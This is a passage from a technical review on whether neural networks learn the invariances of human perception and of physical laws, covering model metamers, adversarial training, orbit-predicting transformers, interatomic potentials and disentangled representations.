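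The match is never perfect in a real network, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. Its activations had to match the original's more closely than chance would explain, measured against a million random pairs of training examples, and the network had to put both inputs in the same category. They used only layers through which all the information passes, so a match at one of these layers carries over to all later ones, although earlier layers may respond very differently to the two inputs.

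Feather and colleagues asked people only to name what they saw or heard in model metamers. Requiring a metamer to be indistinguishable from the original, as two lights that match in colour are to people, would be too strict. A network trained only to name objects need not keep details that people can see but don't need for naming. If a network had the same invariances as human object recognition, people would recognise a dog in every metamer of a picture of a dog.

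People must be able to recognise a network's metamers if the network shares their invariances, so an unrecognisable metamer is evidence against the network as a full account of human recognition. Recognisable metamers are not enough to show that the invariances are shared. A system that passed on every pixel unchanged could not recognise anything, but its only metamer would be the original picture, which people would recognise.

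### What people saw and heard

The pictures came from 400 photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, chair and oven. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Someone guessing would be right about 6% of the time. People in an earlier laboratory version scored 89% on natural photographs, and the online participants did at least as well. For the hearing networks, participants listened to two seconds of speech and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words.

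The standard tests covered ten vision networks, five of them trained on larger datasets than the rest, and two hearing networks trained to recognise words. In all twelve, metamers from early layers closely resembled the originals and people recognised them, but recognition declined through the layers. For the last layers of the vision networks, it was close to chance, although the networks classified these metamers as accurately as the originals. Many metamers from late layers looked or sounded like noise. People's wrong answers for the pictures from late layers had no detectable pattern.

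Three of the first five vision networks were then among the top four on Brain-Score. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a layer predicted brain responses and how recognisable its metamers were. This result, from the kind of controlled test that Bowers and his co-authors wanted, supports their complaint that such rankings can miss important differences.

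*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also applies the method to networks that process sets of linked items, which people do not usually compare with perception. It reports extreme invariance, but it measures the differences between inputs with formulas instead of asking people.

### Labels, texture and adversarial training

Training with category labels might have caused the mismatch, since a child learns to see without millions of labelled pictures. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four self-supervised networks, including SimCLR. For some of these networks, metamers from the middle layers were more recognisable than those from comparable networks trained with labels, but people again recognised metamers from the final layers at close to chance. So training a network to have invariances that engineers choose, as SimCLR does,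 does not prevent it from acquiring others that people lack.

Another possible cause was texture, which image networks tend to rely on more than people do. Researchers can reduce this tendency by training a network on photographs redrawn in the styles of various paintings, which keeps the shapes but scrambles the textures. Two networks trained this way had metamers just as unrecognisable as those of ordinary networks.

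In each step of adversarial training, a program finds a small change to a training picture that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the network then trains on the altered picture with its correct label. All five vision networks trained this way in the main comparison had significantly more recognisable metamers than their ordinary counterparts. Training on random changes of the same size did not bring the same benefit, so noise alone does not explain the improvement. People still recognised late metamers less well than natural photographs, and their scores would have been lower if they had named the pictures freely instead of choosing from 16 options.

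Adversarial training also made the hearing networks' metamers more recognisable, especially when it altered an internal representation of the sound's frequencies over time instead of the sound wave. But many metamers from late layers remained unrecognisable.

A network can resist misleading changes without having recognisable metamers, or have recognisable metamers without resisting such changes, because the two properties concern different sets of inputs. A perfectly resistant network would put everything that people cannot distinguish from a picture in the same category as the picture. A network passes the metamer test if people put everything that its layer cannot distinguish from the picture in the same category as the picture. In a comparison of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two properties was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

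Feather and colleagues found a clearer example in two modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One blurred its activations before discarding values, much like Zhang's remedy for aliasing, and the other began with filters and random noise modelled on the first visual area of the brain. They resisted misleading changes equally well, but the first had much more recognisable metamers. The improvement in recognisability was largest in the middle layers and small in the last ones. Reducing aliasing apparently made the invariances of the middle layers more human-like without correcting those of the later layers.

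### Invariances peculiar to one network

Every network that does a task well should have the invariances that the task requires. Recognising chairs, for example, requires ignoring some changes in lighting. Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to the other networks to find out whether the unrecognisable metamers came from such shared invariances.

Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard network, but did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across all the layers tested, the other networks' average score correlated strongly with the human score (at least 0.86 for both vision and hearing).

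Feather and colleagues infer that each network has idiosyncratic invariances, which the task does not require and other networks do not share. A network has far more weights than its task fixes, so training can produce many different functions that agree on natural photographs and disagree elsewhere. On this account, adversarial training removes some of these idiosyncratic invariances rather than replacing them with new ones, because other networks recognise the resulting metamers more easily.

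People might have personal invariances too. The experiment could not test people as it tested networks, because nobody can run gradient descent on a particular person's brain to make pictures that only that person confuses. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing made these invariances much weaker in networks, so a recognition system need not have them to the same degree. This is good evidence that networks can avoid them, but it doesn't show how many such invariances people have.

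The researchers also suggest that the brain may keep an object's identity and orientation separately, instead of discarding information as these networks do. Higgins and colleagues favour this design, which would result in fewer metamers.

### How the search affects the verdict

A program finds only a few of the many inputs that a layer represents alike, so the result depends on how it searches. Nanda and colleagues argue that this is why earlier researchers disagreed about whether late layers have human-like invariances. Some had made the search favour smooth, natural-looking pictures.

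In the adding example, the inputs below all sum to 4, so they all produce the same response as (3,1).

| Extra condition on the search | Result |
|---|---|
| None, starting from (10,−2) | (8,−4) |
| Neighbouring numbers should be similar | (2,2) |
| The result should be far from (3,1) | (104,−100) |

Someone shown only (2,2) might conclude that the response confuses only similar inputs. But the similarity came from the condition, not from the response.

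Nanda and colleagues compared three such searches on real networks. One had no extra condition, one favoured natural-looking pictures, and one, which they called adversarial, favoured pictures that looked unlike the original. They scored a network by the percentage of generated pictures that looked closer to the original than to the starting noise. To test many networks, they used LPIPS, a program that estimates how different two pictures look to people. The first three rows of the table are for networks trained on very small pictures, and the last two for networks trained on larger photographs.

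| Network and training | No condition | Natural-looking | Unlike the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 63 | 79 | 0 |
| Inception-v3, adversarial | 23 | 65 | 3 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 51 | 46 | 14 |

The gap between the two adversarially trained networks for small pictures is 40 points when the search has no condition and 14 when it favours natural-looking pictures. Nanda and colleagues recommend the search without conditions for comparing networks, because the one that favours natural-looking pictures makes networks look better than they are, and the third search makes nearly all of them look equally bad.

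The table is less reliable than it looks, because people judged only pictures from the search without conditions. On those pictures, human judgments and LPIPS ranked the networks similarly, but the scores could be far apart. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, people found the generated picture closer to the original in 99.5% of cases, while the LPIPS score was about 54%. The third search has a further problem, because Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS both to push the pictures away from the originals and to judge how far away they were. LPIPS is built on an image network, so some of those pictures may differ from the originals more by LPIPS's measure than to a human viewer.

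The human score of 99.5% is consistent with the finding that late metamers are hard to recognise. Nanda and colleagues asked people to choose between the original and the noise, which is much easier than naming an object with no original for comparison.

Feather and colleagues had tested a condition favouring smoothness on a standard AlexNet. It made the metamers more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did without it, and they were still far less recognisable than natural photographs. The condition also tended to worsen the match between activations. This partly answers the challenge for one network and one kind of condition, since smoothness alone did not remove the mismatch with human perception.

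A single well-matched metamer that people cannot recognise refutes the claim that a network has the same equivalence classes as people, because that claim covers every input. This is true no matter how the metamer was found, but the search method can affect estimates of how common such metamers are, and therefore which network seems more human-like.

Jacobsen and colleagues produced metamers without a gradual search by using an invertible network, which can be run backwards from its final activations to the picture. These activations consist of 1,000 category scores and a much longer list of numbers that the classifier ignores. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked much like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network was about as accurate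 as standard ones, and a version of the method that used gradient descent also worked on an ordinary 152-layer network.

They also tested a network on a task with a known symmetry. The network had to classify points in a 100-dimensional space by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 10. The correct answer depends only on distance from the centre, so rotation never changes it. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output. Its accuracy on sampled points therefore did not show that it used distance as the task requires.

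Jacobsen and colleagues trace the fault partly to the usual training objective, which rewards scores that predict the label. Once some features predict it well, the network has little reason to use others, even if people would use them. As a remedy, they train a second classifier to find the category in the ignored numbers, while training the main network to leave no information about the category there. They prove that the scores then contain all the information about the category, provided that the second classifier has nothing left to use and the altered pictures meet certain conditions.

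### Stretching and squeezing

A search from noise tends to stop soon after it finds a match, so it may not reveal how far an input can change. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, designed a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze to look for the limits. Its stretch objective is to make a new picture as different as possible from a reference picture, either in the pixels or in some layer. At the same time, its squeeze objective is to keep the response of one chosen unit in a later layer, such as the one that scores "cup", close to its response to the reference. In the adding example, the method would move away from (3,1) along the pairs that sum to 4. A picture counts as a solution if no other candidate does better on one objective without doing worse on the other.

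The program adjusts a list of 4,096 numbers, which an image generator turns into a picture, rather than adjusting pixels directly. In each round it tries several lists and uses the more successful ones to choose the next lists. This requires only the network's responses, not its weights, so researchers could in principle use it on brain cells. Tausani and colleagues have so far only simulated such recordings. The generator learned from natural images, so its pictures are much less noisy than Feather's metamers. It acts as a prior, an advance preference for some pictures over others, so Nanda's warning about extra conditions applies here too.

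In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. Stretching the pixels reduced the unit's response by 34% on average, so the invariance was only approximate. But the resulting pictures were further from the reference in pixels than rotated, shifted or resized copies were, and the most extreme of those copies reduced the response much more. A test limited to familiar geometric transformations would have missed the changes the unit tolerated best.

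Twenty-five people then sorted such pictures into 12 categories. Pictures from the adversarially trained network were more recognisable than those from a standard one at every depth, in agreement with Feather and colleagues. The gap narrowed as the researchers stretched deeper layers, because pictures from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise and those from the standard network became easier.

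Tausani and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possibility is that the adversarially trained network's deep features are closer to those people rely on, so stretching them alters what people need to recognise the object. Stretching a standard network's deep features might instead alter things people pay less attention to.

Feather and colleagues chose the layer at which two inputs had to match, while Tausani and colleagues chose the layer at which they had to differ and required a match at a single later unit. Because depth means different things in the two experiments, their trends can disagree without either being wrong. Stretch-and-Squeeze also suggests that the adversarially trained network agrees with human vision less closely than an older technique implied. The older technique finds the picture that excites a unit most, and people recognised these pictures about as well as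 natural photographs. They did worse on the stretched pictures that the same units tolerated.

The decline with depth does not occur with every kind of adversarial training. The network in the human experiment was trained against changes whose total size across the picture was limited. When Tausani and colleagues instead used a network trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, other networks recognised its pictures equally well or better as the stretched layer got deeper. Pictures from a vision transformer were hardest to recognise when the researchers stretched the pixels. People did not judge the pictures in either comparison.

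### Whether adversarial training makes invariances more human

Some experiments suggest that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to ignore all changes within a fixed pixel distance were more likely than undefended networks to miss changes that altered the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues found that the more resistant a digit-recognition network was to small misleading changes, the more often it disagreed with people about images whose correct label had been altered in this way.

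To make these pictures, their program took a digit, looked for the closest example of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and altered the first to resemble the second. When the program could change each pixel by up to 0.4 of the full range from black to white, people gave a new label to 37% of the digits. When the researchers made the changes by hand within the same limit, people gave a new label to 88%.

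The size of the permitted change probably explains much of the conflict with Feather's results. A limit of 0.4 per pixel allows some changes that turn one digit into another. The limits for Feather's vision networks were at most 8/255 per pixel, or about 0.03, which is too small to turn a photographed bear into a chair. Within that limit, adversarial training teaches a network to ignore only changes that people also ignore. The tests also differed. Tramèr and colleagues slightly altered real digits, while Feather's metamers began as noise and could end up far from any photograph.

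Adversarial training does little to constrain how a network classifies pictures far from the training examples. To study such pictures, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed. One network might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two categories, and ten people judged each picture. The experiment compares where networks and people draw the boundary between categories. It does not test whether people also confuse the pictures that a layer of the network cannot tell apart.

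Each of the four networks used to make the pictures performed close to chance on the pictures designed to target it. They matched people's judgements 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people had put in the same category.

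The design guaranteed the average of 50% over the four networks, because the two targeted networks gave opposite answers on every picture, so exactly one of them agreed with each person. One network could still have scored far above the others, but none did, so none of the four came close to matching the human boundary.

The researchers also tested 17 adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people in 67.3% of judgements on average, while two people agreed with each other in 81.3%. People therefore differed from one another less than the networks differed from them, which partly answers the worry that people have personal peculiarities too. It does not settle the matter, because nobody had designed the pictures to exploit one particular person's vision.

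Among the 17 networks, those that were larger, more accurate or more resistant to misleading changes did not agree better with people. On average, a pair of these networks agreed on 67.2% of the pictures, about as often as a network agreed with a person.

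## Whether networks trained on physical data learn the symmetries of the laws

Comparing a network's invariances with those of a physical law is easier than comparing them with those of people. Researchers have to ask people for their responses, but they can use the law to calculate the correct response to any input, including inputs nobody has observed.

Newton's law of gravity gives a planet the acceleration

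a = −GM r / |r|³,

where r is the planet's position measured from the sun, |r| is its distance from the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is a constant. In units that make GM equal to 1, a planet at (2,0) accelerates by −(2,0)/8, or (−0.25, 0), which is straight towards the sun. A quarter turn about the sun moves the planet to (0,2) and turns the acceleration into (0, −0.25). The formula gives exactly that acceleration at (0,2), so the law is equivariant under rotation. One can test a network for the same symmetry by turning an orbit and checking that the network's prediction turns with it.

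A network can pass this test without having learned the law. The table compares Newton's law with two invented rules. In one, the pull weakens in proportion to distance instead of distance squared. In the other, the vertical part of gravity is 4% too weak.

| Rule | Acceleration at (2,0) | At (0,2) | At (4,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | (−0.25, 0) | (0, −0.25) | (−0.0625, 0) |
| Inverse-distance pull | (−0.25, 0) | (0, −0.25) | (−0.125, 0) |
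| Lopsided gravity | (−0.25, 0) | (0, −0.24) | (−0.0625, 0) |

The inverse-distance pull passes every rotation test but is twice as strong as it should be at a distance of 4. Lopsided gravity fails the test, though its error never exceeds 4%. A network that had learned the law exactly would also have its symmetries, but one that had learned it approximately could have either accuracy or symmetry without the other.

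### Accurate orbits, inconsistent forces

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has got as far as Newton. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than always giving the average.)

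To examine what underlies the predictions, the researchers designed an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is what a learning system tends to infer when its data allow several answers. The probe relies on the idea of a state, which is everything about the present that affects what can happen next. In the board game Othello, the state is the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers further trained copies of the network on many small invented datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state, then examined the copies' answers to new inputs.

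When the number of states is finite, the probe yields two scores. A network respects state if it gives the same answer to inputs in the same state, and it distinguishes state if it tends to give different answers to inputs in different states. A poor score on the first is a kind of oversensitivity, and a poor score on the second is a kind of excessive invariance.

A transformer trained on Othello made legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, so their equivalence classes reflected the task of predicting moves more than the board itself. Training on Othello still taught the transformer something useful about the board. After further training to say which colour had more pieces, it was right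 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

The states of orbits vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a program that had access to the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on a planet. To find a formula that fit its predictions, they used a search method called symbolic regression. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so distance had no effect. The same search, applied to predictions based on the true state, found Newton's law in all five samples.

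The search always returns some formula, so the five it found may describe errors in the network's predictions rather than laws the network used. They also give no evidence about whether the network learned rotational symmetry. The researchers let the search use only the two masses and the distance, which don't change when a solar system is rotated, so any formula it could have found was invariant under rotation. Each of the five formulas contains only one of the masses, so they lack another symmetry of Newton's law, that swapping the two masses leaves the strength of the force unchanged. But the suns in the data were at least 500 times as heavy as the planets, so the network was never trained on anything like a swapped pair.

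### Bins, noise and a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. Before training, the network's codes for two neighbouring bins are no more similar than its codes for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

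The trained network had learned the spatial arrangement of the bins only roughly. The best weighted sum of the numbers in each bin's code matched the bin's true coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the codes, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Each bin still had its own code, which identified its position, but distances are hard to calculate from such codes, and the law of gravity depends on distance. In smaller experiments, they found that doubling the number of bins required slightly more than twice as much data for an equally good map.

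They avoided the problem by giving a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but this let small errors build up. To predict a long stretch of an orbit, the network has to use its own predictions as inputs, and the errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network better at correcting them. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every amount of data tested.

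Even then, whether the network represented forces precisely depended on how many earlier positions it could use. The table gives the R² of the best weighted sum of activations for each kind of quantity.

| Positions available | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a network with a long memory fits an ellipse to past positions and extends the curve, as Kepler might have done, while one with a short memory calculates the force, as Newton did. The ellipse-fitting network predicted orbits more accurately, which they attribute to its greater robustness to noise.

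### Whether the law was learned or supplied

The choice of two positions came from Newtonian mechanics. For a short time step, the next position is approximately

2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet moves from (1.995, −0.141) to (2, 0) in one time step of 0.2, the value used in the experiment, and its acceleration at (2, 0) is (−0.25, 0). The formula puts it next at (1.995, 0.141), which is correct for a circular orbit. The network already has the first two terms as inputs, so it only has to work out the acceleration. A network that predicts accurately from two positions can hardly avoid calculating the force in some form. But it had to learn how the force depends on position, because it was not given the rule that gravity points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance.

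The task was also easier than the original one because Liu and colleagues kept GM equal to 1 in every orbit, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass from half to five times that of our sun. Two positions aren't enough to determine the star's mass, because a planet could pass through both under a weak pull or a strong one. A model that remembered only two positions therefore could not have solved the original problem, though three positions would contain the information needed to work out the mass.

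Earlier successes depended on even more physics in the design. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of motions of the sun, planets and large moons, and used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravity from the network. They also inferred the bodies' masses. But they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, along with symmetry under shifts and rotations, so the network did not learn those symmetries from the data.

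Liu and colleagues instead supplied rotation through the data by giving each simulated orbit a random orientation, which has the same effect as augmentation. The best weighted sums matched both components of the force almost perfectly across these orbits, so they must have rotated almost correctly with the planet. This is good evidence of a learned equivariance, but only for orientations like those in training. Showing transfer to new orientations would require withholding some from training, as Perin and Deny did with digits.

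An ellipse-fitting network can have as much symmetry as one that calculates forces. Rotating the observed positions rotates the best-fitting ellipse by the same angle. The length of the ellipse determines the planet's energy, and the long-memory network also represented the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which stays constant along an orbit under an inverse-square force. This network therefore represented conserved quantities well, even though it represented the force less precisely.

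### Which symmetries are worth learning

Chemists and engineers have compared built-in with learned symmetry on much larger problems than orbits. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* compared an ordinary transformer with one that had built-in symmetry, using data on colliding rigid objects. At the same amount of computation, the transformer with built-in symmetry had about half the error. Based on the fitted trend, the ordinary transformer would need roughly 13 times as much computation to halve its error. But these comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time, and the software for the transformer with built-in symmetry was slower. The experiments, from 2024, also used at most about a millionth of the computation that went into the largest language models of that time.

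Newer evidence comes from interatomic potentials, which give the energy of a group of atoms from their positions and elements. The force on each atom follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves. Networks trained on slow quantum-mechanical calculations can give nearly the same results much faster. When all the atoms are rotated together, the energy must stay the same and the forces must rotate with the atoms.

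In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. They assumed that a potential can change substantially when an atom moves by a tenth of an ångström (a hundred-billionth of a metre), so the copies must be about that close together.

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
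|---|---|
| Inversion (moving every atom to the opposite side of a point) | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating box 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

In unlimited space, the number of possible shifts would be infinite, which is why even the potentials that chemists call "unconstrained" almost always have symmetry under shifts and reordering built in. When such a network learns to handle rotation, its design already supplies these other symmetries. The estimate for rotation also makes learning look easier, because large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

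### What a slightly broken symmetry does

By Noether's theorem, a potential that is not invariant under rotation need not conserve angular momentum. Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, looked for this effect with PET, a transformer-based potential without built-in rotational symmetry. They trained it on 1,593 arrangements of closely packed water molecules, randomly rotating each one anew on every pass through the data.

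They then simulated one water molecule in empty space. Nothing outside the molecule acted on it, so its angular momentum should have stayed constant. Instead, the direction of the angular momentum slowly drifted because the potential exerted a small twisting force. Averaging the potential's predictions over 36 orientations greatly slowed the drift.

In liquid water, the broken symmetry made no practical difference. Langer and colleagues simulated 512 molecules and found almost no preferred direction. Within statistical error, the molecules were arranged the same way, and moved and turned at the same speed, with and without averaging. PET was trained on packed molecules, so the lone molecule was far outside its training data. Moskalev and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks, whose learned invariance weakened on unfamiliar pictures. PET's simulation of the lone molecule still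 remained stable, however.

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured the asymmetry of a newer version of PET directly. They rotated a structure in many ways, turned each prediction back to the original orientation and calculated the standard deviation of the results, called the equivariance error. For lopsided gravity at a distance of 2, the inward pull after each of four quarter turns is 0.25, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.24, so the error is 0.005. For the inverse-distance pull, the error is zero at every distance, even where the pull is twice the correct value.

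In PET, the equivariance error was typically 10% of the total error for energies and 31% for forces that the network predicted directly. PET started training with a strong bias towards invariance and learned equivariance later. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its force predictions mostly stayed the same when the atoms were rotated. Then the part that rotates with the atoms, as a force should, abruptly became dominant.

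### Accuracy and symmetry in the newest potentials

Bigi and colleagues trained a PET network with 730 million weights on large collections of materials. On a public test of finding stable materials, it did about as well as the best potentials with built-in rotational symmetry. They also trained a smaller PET network, with 190 million weights, on molecules. It predicted energies more accurately than the three other potentials in the comparison for all seven kinds of molecule tested, and forces more accurately for five. PET needed more passes through the data than potentials with built-in symmetry, but each pass took less compute. For colliding objects, by contrast, the equivariant network was better at every level of compute. The tasks and network designs differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but together they show that built-in symmetry does not always give better predictions.

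In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) reached a conclusion about PET that seems much less favourable. They tested 64 potentials for properties that any correct potential must have, including rotational symmetry. The table shows their rotation scores beside Bigi and colleagues' accuracy scores on stable materials. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and the two studies may have tested slightly different versions of the potentials.

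| Potential | Rotation built in | Finding stable materials | Rotation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | No | 0.924 | 0.000 |
| eSEN | Yes | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| NequIP | Yes | 0.906 | 0.997 |

A score of zero looks like a complete failure to learn the symmetry, but the scale is very strict. The score is

exp(−d / 0.001),

where d is the size of the departure from symmetry. A departure of 0.001 gives a score of 0.37, and one of 0.01 gives 0.00005, which rounds to 0.000. The score therefore identifies networks that are not exactly symmetric but cannot separate a small asymmetry from a large one. It is compatible with the modest equivariance errors that Domina and colleagues found.

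Hänseroth and Dreßler suggest adding rotated copies to the training data. PET's developers already use random rotations, but according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of random copies, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many copies. Averaging predictions over many orientations reduces the error more directly, but each extra orientation slows the calculation.

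Exact symmetry can also keep simulated atoms in an unstable arrangement. Titanium atoms in a body-centred cubic arrangement are unstable at low temperatures, but all the forces on them cancel by symmetry, so an exactly equivariant potential leaves them there. When Bigi and colleagues used PET to find a stable arrangement, its small asymmetry was enough to move the atoms towards one. Real atoms would also leave the unstable arrangement, because heat constantly disturbs them, but the simulated atoms left because of PET's symmetry error.

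In the opposite case, a potential had the right symmetries but, like the inverse-distance pull, got the forces badly wrong. Hänseroth and Dreßler took MACE, a potential with built-in rotational symmetry, and trained it further on a single material, molybdenum disulfide. The simplest of three training methods gave the smallest force errors on new examples of that material, and the resulting potential passed the rotation test to within rounding error. But when they used it to simulate a sulphur crystal at room temperature, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140.

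### Finding conserved quantities

Other methods look for the conserved quantities that accompany symmetries. AI Poincaré, which Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark published in 2021, counts them from a record of how a system moves. The position and velocity of a planet in a plane make up four numbers, which can be treated as a point in four-dimensional space. Each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension from the region the point can reach as the planet moves. Under Newton's law, the orbit is a closed loop, which has one dimension, so there are 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities, namely the energy, the angular momentum and the orientation of the ellipse. Under the inverse-distance pull, the orbit generally does not close, and the point gradually covers a two-dimensional surface, so only the energy and the angular momentum are conserved.

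To measure the dimension of the surface on which the recorded points lie, AI Poincaré shifts the points slightly at random and trains a network to move them back to it. The network learns to correct movements away from the surface but not movements along it, so the number of independent directions it corrects gives the number of conserved quantities. Liu and Tegmark tested the method on five systems, including three bodies attracting one another by gravity, and it found all the exactly conserved quantities.

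The method does not need the equations of motion, but it needs precise measurements of the system's complete state, taken for long enough to cover the surface. Someone who recorded only a planet's positions would first have to realise that velocity matters. Finding a formula for each conserved quantity, rather than just counting them, also requires symbolic regression with a chosen list of mathematical operations. A later version, from 2022, starts from the equations of motion, so someone must find those before it can find conservation laws.

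Hamiltonian neural networks, which Sam Greydanus, Misko Dzamba and Jason Yosinski introduced in 2019, have a conservation law built in. The network does not predict the motion directly. It calculates a single number H from the positions q and momenta p, and the motion follows from Hamilton's equations:

rate of change of q = ∂H/∂p, and rate of change of p = −∂H/∂q.

The rate of change of H is then

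(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

H is therefore constant whatever the network's weights, even before training, apart from small errors in the numerical simulation. Training determines only which quantity H is. The built-in conservation law would be wrong for a pendulum slowed by friction.

This design does not build in rotational symmetry. If training made H vary slightly with direction, the network would still conserve its own version of energy exactly, but a planet's angular momentum would drift, much as the water molecule's did. The network will conserve angular momentum as well only if it learns an H that is the same in every direction or its designers build that symmetry in.

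Most interatomic potentials conserve energy by calculating forces from a single energy function. Some networks predict the forces directly, which is two to three times faster. Such a network gives the same forces for the same positions at any time, so it has the time symmetry that Noether's theorem links to energy conservation. Yet its simulations can steadily gain or lose energy, because the theorem applies only to systems whose motion comes from a Lagrangian, and directly predicted forces need not come from one. Bigi and colleagues know of no simple way to teach energy conservation by data augmentation. Rotated copies of a structure can teach a network rotational symmetry, but no transformation of a single example can teach it that all its forces must come from the same energy function.

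## Obeying a symmetry and representing it

A network that predicts forces from the positions of atoms alone obeys the symmetry under shifts in time because it never receives the time as an input. Nothing in it represents time or a shift in time. In the extreme case, a constant function, such as a program that answers "chair" to every picture, is invariant under every transformation but represents none of them.

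A system obeys a symmetry if its responses satisfy the formula for invariance or equivariance, which anyone can check by transforming the inputs and comparing the outputs. To represent the symmetry, the system must also contain something that stands for the transformation. Researchers disagree about what this requires. Some ask for a code whose parts match the parts of the symmetry group, others for a computation that uses the transformation, and others for people who can interpret the system.

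### A code with a part for each kind of change

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposes a standard for codes and illustrates it with a coloured object on a grid. The object can move horizontally or vertically, reappearing at the opposite edge if it leaves the grid, and its colour can change in steps around a circle of hues. The horizontal moves, the vertical moves and the colour changes each form a subgroup, a smaller group within the group of all these transformations.

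Suppose there are four columns, four rows and four colours, and a network codes the object as (column, row, colour). Moving the object one step to the right changes (2,3,1) to (3,3,1), and changing its colour by one step gives (2,3,2). A code like this is disentangled, which means that it meets three conditions:

- It is equivariant, so every change in the world has a matching change in the code.
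- It divides into parts, one for each subgroup.
- Each part changes under its own subgroup and under no other.

An equivariant code need not have separate parts for position and colour. A network could instead use a list of 64 numbers, one for each combination of position and colour, with a 1 for the actual combination and 0 everywhere else. Every move or colour change puts the 1 in a different place, so this code is equivariant too, but no division of the list separates position from colour. A program using it would have to learn what a colour change does at each of the 16 positions separately, whereas a program using (column, row, colour) could learn it once.

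The last condition needs a strict reading, in which each part must change under its own subgroup. Otherwise a constant function, such as one that always outputs (0,0,0), would count as representing everything.

Higgins and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and reconstructs the picture from them, on images of such a world. It developed separate numbers for column, row and colour, but arranged the values of each along a line instead of a circle. A step off the right edge of the grid is like any other step in that world, but it produced a large jump in the column number. The network had separated the subgroups but did not capture the fact that repeating a move eventually brings the object back.

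The definition also explains why some changes cannot have separate parts of a code. If two changes affect different parts, their order cannot matter. But turning an object by 90° about one axis and then by 90° about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. Rotations about the three axes must therefore share one part, although colour can have a separate one.

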